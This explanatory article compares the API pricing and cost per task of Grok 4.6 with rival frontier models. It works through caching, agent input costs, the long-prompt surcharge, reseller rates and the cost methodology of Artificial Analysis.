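# Grok 4.6: pricing and cost per task compared with rival frontier models

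## Grok 4.6 and how AI models are billed

Grok 4.6 is a large language model that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released on 12 August 2026. The company built it mainly to work as an agent. An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web search or a program that runs code, reading the results and choosing the next step until it finishes or reaches a limit. Developers who use the model in their own software pay by the token, a unit of text roughly three to four characters long. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) lists prices of $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million tokens it generates, well below what SpaceXAI's closest rivals charged that month.

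The August figures are already dated. SpaceXAI released a successor, Grok 4.7, on 21 September, with a larger base model and the same two rates (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis has put a deprecation notice on its page for the older model, *Grok 4.6*, and recommends considering Grok 4.7 instead. Buyers in December 2026 face a slightly different choice from buyers in August, but the arithmetic behind it hasn't changed.

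### The model, its makers and its rivals

Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026) and renamed it SpaceXAI in July (it-daily, *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*). In October, Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The developer documentation uses all three names, depending on when the company last updated each page.

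SpaceX also bought Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI models. It exercised a $60 billion option on the company shortly after listing its own shares in June, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) said the deal was expected to close in the third quarter. The purchase matters here because Cursor is one of the main places where people use Grok, and because CursorBench, one of the benchmarks in the Grok 4.6 launch post, comes from a company in the same group as the model.

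Grok 4.5 had come out five weeks earlier, on 8 July, and Axios' *Scoop* on that launch gave the same prices of $2 and $6. To make Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI ran a longer supplemental training stage than Grok 4.5 had received, using model-written material on reasoning and technical subjects along with engineering data. It then used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked examples for the next stage, across different effort settings and kinds of agent software, and finished with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on agent tasks such as web development and computer-aided design. The context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, stayed at 500,000 tokens, which is roughly 1.5 to 2 million characters, or about three long novels.

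In August, a buyer would have compared Grok 4.6 with models from four other developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored most of them at the Grok 4.6 launch on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 led with 63 and 62, followed by Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 61 each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored just below them at the same measured cost per task as Grok 4.6. DeepSeek V4, also Chinese, scored much lower. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a chart on which its small Flash version scored about 50 at roughly $0.028 per task, a thirtieth of Grok 4.6's cost.

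### What goes on the bill

Providers charge separately for input and output. Input is everything the customer's software sends, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and tool call results. Output is everything the model generates. Output costs more per token than input, and three times as much for Grok 4.6.

Much of that output is reasoning that the customer can't read. Grok 4.6 reasons before it answers, and xAI bills the reasoning tokens at the full output rate, according to its *Usage & Pricing*. The company also encrypts them, so the customer sees only how many there were. If someone sends a 1,000-token question and the model uses 5,000 tokens on reasoning and 300 on the answer, the input costs $0.002 and the 5,300 output tokens cost $0.0318.

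How long the model reasons depends partly on a setting called reasoning effort. SpaceXAI's *Reasoning* lists four levels for Grok 4.6: low, medium, high (the default) and xhigh. Customers can turn reasoning down but not off. Other developers have their own scales, some with a top level called max. This complicates comparisons, because a model's quality and cost both change with its effort setting. SpaceXAI's launch table, for instance, compares Grok 4.6 at high effort with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 at max.

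Then there is cached input. When a request opens with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the work it has already done on that text and charge less for it. xAI's *Prompt Caching* describes this as automatic. OpenAI has a similar system, and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* puts the possible saving on input at up to 90 percent, for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. For Grok 4.6 the cached rate is $0.50 per million, a quarter of the ordinary input price, according to xAI's *grok-4.6*, which also sets higher rates for very long prompts. For an ordinary request, then, the bill in dollars is

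(2 × new input + 0.50 × cached input + 6 × output) ÷ 1,000,000

with reasoning tokens counted as output.

### Why agents pay mainly for input

Output made up 94 percent of the cost of the single question above, but when a model works as an agent, most of the cost comes from input. The model keeps no memory between requests, so at every turn it has to process the whole record of the work so far, including the original instructions, each step it took and each tool result. The software that manages this is called the harness. It supplies the model's tools and prompts, runs the tool calls, limits the number of turns and sends the growing record back to the model each time. Cursor and SpaceXAI's own coding agent, Grok Build, are both harnesses.

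In this example, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and works for 50 turns with perfect caching. On each turn it writes 500 tokens, including reasoning, and its tools return another 1,500, so the record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn.

| Turn | Total input | Of which cached | Of which new | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
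| 25 | 58,000 | 56,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 106,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| All 50 turns | 2,950,000 | 2,842,000 | 108,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost of all 50 | $1.64 | $1.42 | $0.22 | $0.15 |

The record never exceeds about 110,000 tokens, but the customer pays for nearly 3 million input tokens because the model processes most of the record dozens of times. Input accounts for $1.64 of the $1.79 bill, or 92 percent, even with the discount for cached tokens.

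Artificial Analysis used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, about 57 to one, to run its current Intelligence Index on Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort. At list prices, the output would cost around $480, and the input would cost about $2,275 even if every token qualified for the cached rate. The firm wrote in August that the output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads". That is true for hard questions that the model answers in one go, but for agent work, which SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 to do, the input and cached rates matter at least as much as the $6 output rate.

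Doubling the number of turns more than doubles the input tokens, because the agent processes its growing record again on every turn. If the agent in the table ran for 100 turns instead of 50, it would process 10.9 million input tokens, 3.7 times as many. On AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis counted about 53 turns per task for Grok 4.6 and about 103 for Claude Opus 5 at max effort. A gap of that size could affect the bill as much as a large difference in list price, depending on how fast each model's record grows.

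The caching discount is also easy to lose. It applies only to an unbroken run of identical text from the start of the prompt, so if a harness edits, removes or reorders an earlier message, everything after the change is billed at the full rate. SpaceXAI's *What Breaks Caching* tells developers to add only to the end, and says the most common mistake is leaving out the model's earlier reasoning when sending the record back. A request can also miss the cache if it goes to a different server, which may have nothing stored. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6* (2026), the model's developer guide, therefore recommends tagging each conversation with a key that keeps its requests on one server. If the agent in the table missed the cache on every turn, its 50 turns would cost $6.05 instead of $1.79 for the same work at the same list price.

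For long agent runs, the guide also recommends compaction, which means replacing a long record with a shorter one. The model then has less to reread on each later turn, but changing the text causes a cache miss. Whether compaction saves money depends on how many turns remain.

### Price per token, cost per task and cost per completed task

People often use "cost" for three different quantities, and a good deal of the disagreement over Grok 4.6 comes from sliding between them.

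The price per token is a published rate, and it can't be used to predict how many tokens a job will take.

Cost per task is the average bill for one attempt at a task in a given benchmark, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It depends on the list price, how many tokens the model tends to use, the effort setting, the harness and the tasks. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 share the $2 and $6 rates, but MindStudio, a vendor of AI software, read their costs off Artificial Analysis's chart as about 36 and 83 cents per task. The rise in the cached rate from $0.30 to $0.50 explains some of the difference, but it would raise even a bill made up entirely of cached input by only two thirds, and the cost per task more than doubled. Grok 4.6 must also have used more tokens per task.

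Cost per task also depends on the benchmark, so a figure means little without the test's name and version. Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort costs $4.68 per task on the current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The list price has not changed since August, but the index's evaluations have, so the $4.68 is not evidence that the model has become more expensive to run.

Cost per completed task is the expected cost of getting one success, including failed attempts. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a customer who retries until one succeeds needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and so pays *c*/*p* on average. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) applies this formula to an attempt that uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. On Grok 4.5, such an attempt costs $0.19, and the cost per completed task is $0.21 at a 90 percent success rate and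 $0.30 at 65 percent.

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate can change which model is cheaper. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time costs $1.25 per success, while one that costs $1.00 and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $1.11. This formula favors the weaker model because it assumes that retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts, although a model that fails a task once may well fail it again. It also assumes that detecting a failure costs nothing.

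Sources calculate "cost per task" differently. PitchBook includes retries in its "cost per task" columns, but Artificial Analysis does not include them in its figure. MindStudio incorrectly describes the Artificial Analysis figure as cost per "completed" task.

### The claims about Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's own claim is about price per token. Grok 4.6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. According to Artificial Analysis, those prices are at least 60 percent lower than those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

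In the title of its launch post, Artificial Analysis credits Grok 4.6 with "standout agentic performance at lower cost". This refers to cost per task, which it measured at an average of $0.84 on the August version of its index. The post places the model on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model was both cheaper per task and at least as good. Several models with very different prices can be on that frontier, so being on it doesn't make a model the cheapest or the best value for every buyer.

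Claims of a percentage saving need closer reading. A hypothetical claim that Grok 4.6 nearly matches Claude Fable 5 Max at 85 percent lower cost, for example, combines a judgment about quality with one about money. The 85 percent could refer to list prices, the cost per attempt or the cost per success, and a saving of that size on one measure doesn't imply the same saving on the other two.

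## What Grok 4.6 and its rivals charge

Grok 4.6 costs $2.00 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $6.00 for output when the prompt is shorter than 200,000 tokens. For prompts of 200,000 tokens or more, SpaceXAI doubles these rates to $4.00, $1.00 and $12.00 and applies them to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens.

### The jump at 200,000 tokens

Once a prompt crosses SpaceXAI's threshold, the higher rate applies to all of its tokens, not just those above the threshold. A prompt of 199,000 new tokens costs $0.398, and a prompt of 201,000 costs $0.804. The extra 2,000 tokens make the prompt 1 percent longer and add about 41 cents to the bill, or $203 per million extra tokens. The reply also costs twice as much, with the price of 2,000 tokens rising from 1.2 cents to 2.4 cents.

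An agent can build up a prompt longer than a novel without anybody noticing, because the cached part of its record counts toward the length. The agent in the earlier example starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 a turn. Its 95th turn sends 198,000 tokens and costs 10.5 cents, while its 96th sends 200,000 and costs 21.2 cents. Every later turn costs slightly more than that.

This strengthens the case for compaction, at least near the threshold. Suppose the agent stops at 198,000 tokens and writes a 10,000-token summary. Rereading the cached record costs 9.9 cents and writing the summary costs 6 cents. The next turn then costs about 3 cents instead of 21, so the summary pays for itself almost at once, unless it leaves out something the agent has to find again.

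The rule is older than Grok 4.6. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to SpaceXAI's documentation, recorded separate price rows for long prompts on 14 July, four weeks before the launch.

### Speed, tools and other extras

SpaceXAI's launch post mentions a fast variant at twice the price. In Cursor, this variant costs $4 for new input, $1 for cached input and $12 for output. Cursor's page for the model lists fast as the default speed on Pro and higher plans, so developers on those plans pay double the advertised rates unless they change the setting. Cursor's 50 percent discount in the first week brought the fast variant down to the advertised rates, and the same usage cost twice as much once the discount ended.

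Customers who call the model directly can ask for priority processing, which also doubles every rate. xAI's *Pricing* states that the premium applies only when the response confirms that the request ran at priority. Keeping processing inside the United States adds 10 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar surcharges. Anthropic doubles the price of Claude Opus 5 in fast mode and adds 10 percent for processing in the United States. OpenAI also doubles the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode. A buyer who needs speed pays about twice as much at any of these three companies, so their relative prices barely change.

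SpaceXAI charges separately for tools that run on its servers. A web search costs half a cent, the same as 2,500 tokens of new input, and the customer also pays for the search results as input. Running code costs half a cent per call, and searching a customer's stored document collections costs a quarter of a cent. Anthropic charges one cent per web search, and Moonshot charges 0.4 cents.

Searching X, Musk's social network, can cost far more. *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) recorded a launch-day fee of $5 per 1,000 searches. By October, SpaceXAI was charging $5 per 1,000 posts returned, including quoted posts and the posts that others replied to. The cost of a search that returns 40 posts therefore rose from half a cent at launch in August to 20 cents. The fee for searching attached files fell from $10 per 1,000 calls to $5.

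SpaceXAI also charges for requests it refuses. A customer using its Responses API (the company's main programming interface) pays $0.05 if the filter catches a breach of the usage guidelines before the model starts writing. That is more than an ordinary short question costs, but the effect is small for a business that passes on messages from the public. If the filter stops one request in a hundred, the fee adds a twentieth of a cent to the average request.

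Batch processing makes a bigger difference. Several providers give a discount to customers who can wait up to a day for results. Anthropic takes 50 percent off. SpaceXAI takes 20 percent off Grok 4.3 and the Grok 4.20 models but offers no discount on Grok 4.6. In July, SpaceXAI rejected all batch requests for Grok 4.5, as Tech Dev Notes recorded.

With the discount, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, costs $1.00 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $5.00 for output, all below Grok 4.6's rates. Opus 5 costs $2.50, $0.25 and $12.50. It is still more expensive than Grok 4.6 for a question with no cached input, but its cached input costs half as much as Grok's.

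### Buying through Amazon, Microsoft, Google or OpenRouter

Amazon began selling Grok 4.6 on 18 August through Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. Customers pay SpaceXAI's list price if they let Amazon process their requests anywhere in the world. Keeping requests in one region or within the United States raises the rates by 10 percent, to $2.20, $0.55 and $6.60. SpaceXAI charges the same premium for its own American endpoint.

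On Bedrock, Amazon charges less than SpaceXAI for both non-urgent and urgent work. Bedrock's Flex tier, for non-urgent work, costs half the standard rate, which brings Grok 4.6 down to $1.00, $0.25 and $3.00 on worldwide routing. Flex can substitute for a batch discount, which SpaceXAI doesn't offer. Bedrock's priority tier costs 1.75 times the standard rate, compared with two times at SpaceXAI.

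According to its documentation, Amazon sets reasoning effort to low unless the customer changes it, while SpaceXAI's default is high. The same request could therefore cost less and return a weaker answer on Amazon because of the lower effort, not because of Amazon's rates. The documentation also lists a single set of prices, with no higher tier for long prompts, although Amazon accepts prompts of up to 500,000 tokens. A customer with many long documents might save a lot there, but it would be worth confirming this on a real invoice first.

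Microsoft sells the model through Azure as a preview. Its model page lists a context window limit of 200,000 tokens, so customers can't run the longest jobs and would almost never pay the doubled rates. The price depends on the type of deployment, and Microsoft also sells reserved capacity. Google Cloud has offered the model since 21 August. Google's model page lists a quota of 13 requests and 188,000 input tokens a minute, so an agent that sends a 100,000-token record each turn could take only one turn a minute.

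OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to whichever provider a customer prefers, adds nothing to the token price. OpenRouter's *SpaceXAI* lists offers at $2 and $6, $2.20 and $6.60 (Amazon's price), and $4 and $12. OpenRouter makes its money from a fee on credit purchases, which Kharisma found to be 5.5 percent with a minimum of $0.80. With that fee, a customer who buys credit in large amounts pays the equivalent of $2.11 and $6.33 for the $2 and $6 offer.

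Cursor's team plans make Grok cheaper relative to its rivals. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists a fee of $0.25 per million tokens, including cached tokens, for models from other companies, but exempts Grok. For a model that costs $0.50 per million cached input tokens, the fee raises the price of the tokens agents use most by 50 percent.

### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

Musk's company has charged less for a full-sized Grok than Grok 4.6's $2 and $6, though these rates look low beside Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In March 2026, the independent price tracker UsagePricing (2026) listed Grok 4 at $3 and $15 and a test version of Grok 4.20 at $2 and $6. By 13 July, the company had cut Grok 4.20 to $1.25 and $2.50 and was selling Grok 4.3 at the same rates, according to Tech Dev Notes. It returned to $2 and $6 for Grok 4.5, released that month, and kept those rates for Grok 4.6.

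Grok 4.6's output price is 60 percent lower than Grok 4's but 2.4 times Grok 4.3's. A question with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 1.75 cents on Grok 4.3 and 3.2 cents on Grok 4.6. Grok 4.3 also accepts prompts twice as long. Grok 4.5 was cheap compared with Anthropic's Opus family, though not for a Grok model. In a post that Axios quoted, Musk pitched it against Opus as "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost."

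Cached input is the only rate that differs between the two models, at $0.30 per million tokens on Grok 4.5 and $0.50 on Grok 4.6. According to Kharisma, SpaceXAI cut Grok 4.5's cached rate some time after its launch, then launched Grok 4.6 at the original rate. By that account, SpaceXAI never raised a price but did not extend the discount to Grok 4.6. If both models use the same number of tokens, an agent turn with 100,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and 1,000 of output costs 4.6 cents on Grok 4.5 and 6.6 cents on Grok 4.6, or 43 percent more.

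### What the rivals charged in August

Several developers changed their prices within weeks of the Grok 4.6 launch, so a comparison needs a date.

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the largest, then Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 30 July, announced price cuts of 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna but left Sol's price unchanged. Sol therefore cost $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output on the day Grok 4.6 came out, according to the forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. Nine days later, OpenAI cut those rates to $4, $0.40 and $20. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the lower rates as promotional and available until at least 21 November.

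DeepSeek, by contrast, raised its prices. It had cut the price of V4 Pro, the larger of its V4 models, by 75 percent in May, according to the timeline in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026). The day after the Grok launch, DeepSeek (2026) announced higher rates from 16 August, with separate peak and off-peak prices. V4 Pro's output price went from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, and its cached rate rose about sixfold even off-peak. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which are business hours in Beijing. An American office would pay off-peak rates all day, while a European one would pay peak rates for much of the morning.

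Anthropic did not change its rates. It had announced an increase for Sonnet 5 from September, but the increase never took effect, according to eesel's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). The Claude prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August.

The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens. Providers charge the cache write price, instead of the ordinary input price, for text they store so that later requests can reuse it.

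| Model | New input | Cached input | Cache write | Output | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | no fee listed | $6.00 | all rates double from 200,000 tokens |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 | no surcharge |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25.00 | no surcharge |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 | no surcharge |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, to 20 August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $30.00 | above 272,000: input doubles, output rises by half |
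| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $5.00 | $20.00 | same |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $12.00 | same |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $1.20 | same |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | no fee listed | $15.00 | no surcharge |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 16 August | $0.435 | $0.0036 | no fee listed | $0.87 | none listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, then off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | no fee listed | $1.98 | none listed |
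| DeepSeek V4 Flash, to 16 August | $0.14 | $0.0028 | no fee listed | $0.28 | none listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, then off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | no fee listed | $0.66 | none listed |

Anthropic's cache-write fee in the table covers five minutes of storage, and an hour costs twice the input price. Anthropic's *Pricing* states that a 900,000-token request is billed at the same rate per token as a 9,000-token one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the cache-write and long-prompt rates for all three GPT-5.6 sizes. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's rates on Kimi's developer site, and Kimi's *API pricing* states that they don't vary with length.

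Grok 4.6 has the lowest output price in the table apart from Luna and the two DeepSeek models, but its cached input price of $0.50 is among the highest. Opus 5 and Sol, at its August launch price, cost the same for cached input, and only Fable 5 costs more. Anthropic's 31 August rate card includes Fable 5.1, which keeps Fable 5's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output but cuts cached input to $0.25, half of Grok 4.6's price.

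Artificial Analysis said that Grok 4.6 is at least 60 percent cheaper than Opus 5 and Sol. On launch day, this was true for new input and output, but cached input cost the same for all three models. After Sol's price cut, Grok 4.6 was 50 percent cheaper than Sol for new input and more expensive for cached input.

### Three requests at list price

Real requests mix these rates in different proportions. Three cases cover most of the range:

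- a fresh question, with 10,000 tokens of new input and a 2,000-token answer
- one turn of an agent, with 100,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output
- a 250,000-token document that the model hasn't processed before, with a 2,000-token answer

Output includes reasoning in each case. The costs leave out cache-write fees and assume that every model uses the same number of tokens.

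| Model | Fresh question | Agent turn | Long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $0.032 | $0.066 | $1.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.200 | $0.200 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.100 | $0.100 | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.040 | $0.040 | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, to 20 August | $0.110 | $0.105 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $0.080 | $0.080 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.044 | $0.042 | $0.52 |
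| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.060 | $0.060 | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak from 16 August | $0.011 | $0.007 | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak from 16 August | $0.004 | $0.002 | $0.06 |

Grok 4.6 costs 68 percent less than Opus 5 on the fresh question, 34 percent less on the agent turn and 21 percent less on the long document. Sonnet 5, Terra and Kimi K3 all cost more than Grok on the fresh question and much less on the other two requests, except that Kimi K3 is only slightly cheaper on the agent turn. Kimi K3 scored almost as well as Grok 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. Its output price is two and a half times Grok's, but an agent that rereads a long record could still cost less to run on it.

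Sol's price cut reduced Grok's price advantage the most. On launch day, Grok cost 71 percent less than Sol on the fresh question, 37 percent less on the agent turn and 22 percent less on the document. From 21 August, it cost 60, 18 and 2 percent less, respectively.

Grok's saving over Sol also depends on the document's length. At 250,000 tokens, the document is past SpaceXAI's threshold but short of OpenAI's, which is about the worst length for Grok in this comparison. A 280,000-token document is past both thresholds. At launch-day prices it would cost $1.14 on Grok and $2.89 on Sol, and the saving would rise from 22 percent back to 60 percent.

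### Why the saving shrinks

The percentage saved by using Grok 4.6 instead of Opus 5 depends on the kind of token and on whether the prompt has crossed the threshold.

| Kind of token | Saving against Opus 5, short prompt | Saving from 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 76% | 52% |
| New input | 60% | 20% |
| Cached input | 0% | none: Grok costs twice as much |

The saving on a whole request is the average of these figures, weighted by each kind of token's share of the Opus bill. For the fresh question, Opus charges 5 cents for input and 5 cents for output, so the saving is the average of 60 and 76 percent, or 68 percent. For the agent turn, half of the Opus bill is cached input, where Grok saves nothing. The other half is split equally between new input and output, so Grok saves 68 percent on that half and 34 percent on the whole turn.

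The long document is nearly all new input, which makes up 96 percent of the Opus bill. Above the threshold, Grok's price for new input is $4, which is 20 percent less than Opus's $5. Including output raises the saving to 21 percent.

When the two unfavorable conditions combine, Grok becomes the more expensive model. If the agent's record grows to 250,000 cached tokens, with the same 5,000 new tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the turn costs 28 cents on Grok and 17.5 cents on Opus 5. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 for long-running agents, but its prices are least competitive on very long runs. Keeping the record under 200,000 tokens avoids the problem, since below that length no Grok rate is higher than the matching Opus rate.

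Cache-write fees, however, increase Grok's saving over Opus 5. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to store new text for an Opus agent's next turn, while SpaceXAI charges its ordinary $2.00. If the agent stores all 5,000 new tokens, the turn on Opus costs 10.6 cents instead of 10, and Grok's saving rises from 34 to 38 percent. Over the 50-turn run in the earlier example, Grok costs $1.79, and Opus costs $2.59 without write fees or $2.72 with them. Grok's saving is therefore 31 percent without the fees and 34 percent with them.

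The fee matters more for long documents. If a lawyer asks several questions about the same 250,000-token file, storing it on Opus 5 raises the cost of the first question to $1.61, against $1.02 on Grok. After that, each 2,000-token answer costs about 17.5 cents on Opus and 27 cents on Grok, because Grok charges its long-prompt rate of $1.00 per million tokens for cached text. Opus becomes cheaper in total at the sixth follow-up question if the lawyer never pauses for more than five minutes, after which the stored copy expires.

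Grok's price advantage also depends on where the customer buys the model. On a Cursor team plan, the surcharge on other companies' models raises the cost of the Opus agent turn to 12.7 cents and Grok's saving to 48 percent at its standard speed. At the fast speed, which Cursor selects by default, the same turn costs 13.2 cents with Grok, slightly more than with Opus.

### The same text can be a different number of tokens

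A million tokens is a different amount of text at each company, but all these comparisons treat the token as a fixed unit. Each developer trains its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. One tokenizer may have a single token for a long word or a common piece of code that another breaks into three. Anthropic warns that the token count also changes with language and content.

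If Opus's tokenizer produced 20 percent more tokens than Grok's for the same text, the saving from using Grok would rise from 68 to 73 percent on the fresh question and from 34 to 45 percent on the agent turn. If it produced 20 percent fewer, the savings would fall to 60 and 18 percent. When two models are close in price, as Grok and Kimi K3 are on the agent turn, a 10 percent difference between tokenizers is enough to change which one is cheaper.

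A higher token count can also push a prompt over SpaceXAI's threshold for long-prompt pricing. A file that comes to 190,000 tokens on another company's counter might come to 209,000 on Grok's. The buyer would have budgeted $0.38 at the short-prompt rate but would be charged $0.84.

Providers also add tokens of their own. When a customer gives Claude a tool, Anthropic inserts a few hundred tokens of instructions. Its set of browser tools takes up about 6,600 tokens on Opus 5. Those tokens cost 3.3 cents the first time and a third of a cent on each later turn that reads them from the cache.

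Sending the same sample text to both models and reading the token counts in their responses corrects for all of this on the input side, but not for differences in how long each model reasons.

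## How Artificial Analysis arrived at $0.84 per task

The $0.84 is a weighted average over nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 on each one, calculated the average cost per task, and combined the nine averages using the weights from its Intelligence Index. Long agent jobs carried half the weight and shorter questions the other half. A buyer with a different mix of work will pay a different amount per task.

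### From tokens to dollars

Artificial Analysis outlines the method on its home page. For each evaluation, the firm:

1. runs the model on every task and counts the tokens
2. multiplies each kind of token (new input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers) by its price
3. divides the total by the number of tasks
4. multiplies the result by the evaluation's weight in the index

The nine results add up to the cost per task. SpaceXAI lists no cache-write fee and charges the same rate for reasoning and answers, so for Grok 4.6 the formula is

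cost per task = the sum, over all evaluations, of *w* × (2 × new input + 0.50 × cached input + 6 × output) ÷ (1,000,000 × *n*)

where *w* is the evaluation's weight, *n* is its number of tasks and the token counts are totals for that evaluation. The firm uses the counts that each provider reports, so the cost per task reflects differences between tokenizers, which list prices don't.

The weights have a large effect. For example, suppose an index gives equal weight to two evaluations, one with 1,000 short questions that cost 2 cents each and the other with 100 agent jobs that cost $1.60 each. The weighted cost per task is 81 cents, but dividing the $180 bill by 1,100 tasks gives 16 cents.

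When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task on 16 June, with version 4.1 of the index, it described a simple average, total cost divided by number of tasks. On 30 July it announced a revised method that raised costs slightly and barely changed how models compared, and by August its home page described the weighted average. Switching from the simple average to the weighted one would probably have raised costs much more, because the agent evaluations had half the weight but less than 14 percent of the tasks. The June description was therefore probably imprecise.

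Artificial Analysis estimates the split between new and cached input by combining the token counts from the test run with live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This avoids relying on a single run that might have hit the cache unusually often or rarely, but it makes the published cost sensitive to a rate measured outside the run. Grok 4.6 used 4.55 billion input tokens on the current index. If its hit rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, the bill would rise by about $680, more than the model's entire output cost.

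A model's published cost can therefore change without a new test. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task on 17 July. On 12 August the figure was $0.84, even though the revision in between generally raised costs. The fall could be due to a higher measured hit rate or a new run.

Failed attempts count as tasks in the average cost. They can cost more than successes, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps going until it finishes, runs out of time or reaches the turn limit. Artificial Analysis runs some tasks three or five times to get a steadier score, but it leaves the repeats out of the cost.

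### The evaluations behind the August figure

Grok 4.6 came out six days after version 4.1.1 of the index. In that update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the evaluations and moved to a newer release of the banking test. It announced no change to the weights it published in June, so those still apply.

| Evaluation | Weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 220 work tasks from many occupations, ending in finished files; up to 250 turns |
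| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 software and system tasks at a command line; up to 250 turns |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 97 customer-service cases that draw on about 700 policy documents; up to 200 steps |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 difficult academic questions |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | factual questions, with 8% for accuracy and 4% for not giving false answers |
| SciCode | 8% | Python programs for scientific problems |
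| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 100 questions about sets of documents, each set about 100,000 tokens long |
| CritPt | 6% | 70 research-level physics problems |

The first three evaluations are the agent jobs. Most of the others require only one answer, but some still have long inputs. The input for an AA-LCR question costs up to 20 cents on Grok 4.6, depending on how much of the document set is already cached.

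The $0.84 figure is for high effort, SpaceXAI's default. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists a score of 61 at high effort, which matches the launch announcement, and 60 at xhigh. At low effort the model scored 52 and cost $0.25 per task, so high effort scored nine points higher at more than three times the cost.

### How much of the bill was output

Artificial Analysis's $0.84 figure doesn't fit its remark that output price dominates cost in reasoning-heavy work. Grok 4.6 would have had to generate 70,000 tokens per task for output to make up even half of that figure. In September, it generated about 36,000 per task at the same effort on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those tokens cost 22 cents, about a quarter of $0.84. The August tasks were shorter on the whole, so output's actual share was probably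 lower.

The same calculation works for other runs of Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Some totals are per task, with the index weights applied, and others are for running the whole index once.

| Run | Output tokens | Cost of output | Total cost | Output's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high, version 4.1, per task | 14,000 | $0.08 | $0.31 | 27% |
| Grok 4.5, high, version 4.3, per task | 27,000 | $0.16 | $1.04 | 16% |
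| Grok 4.6, high, version 4.3, per task | 36,000 | $0.22 | $1.86 | 12% |
| Grok 4.6, high, version 4.3, whole index | 94 million | $564 | $2,352 | 24% |
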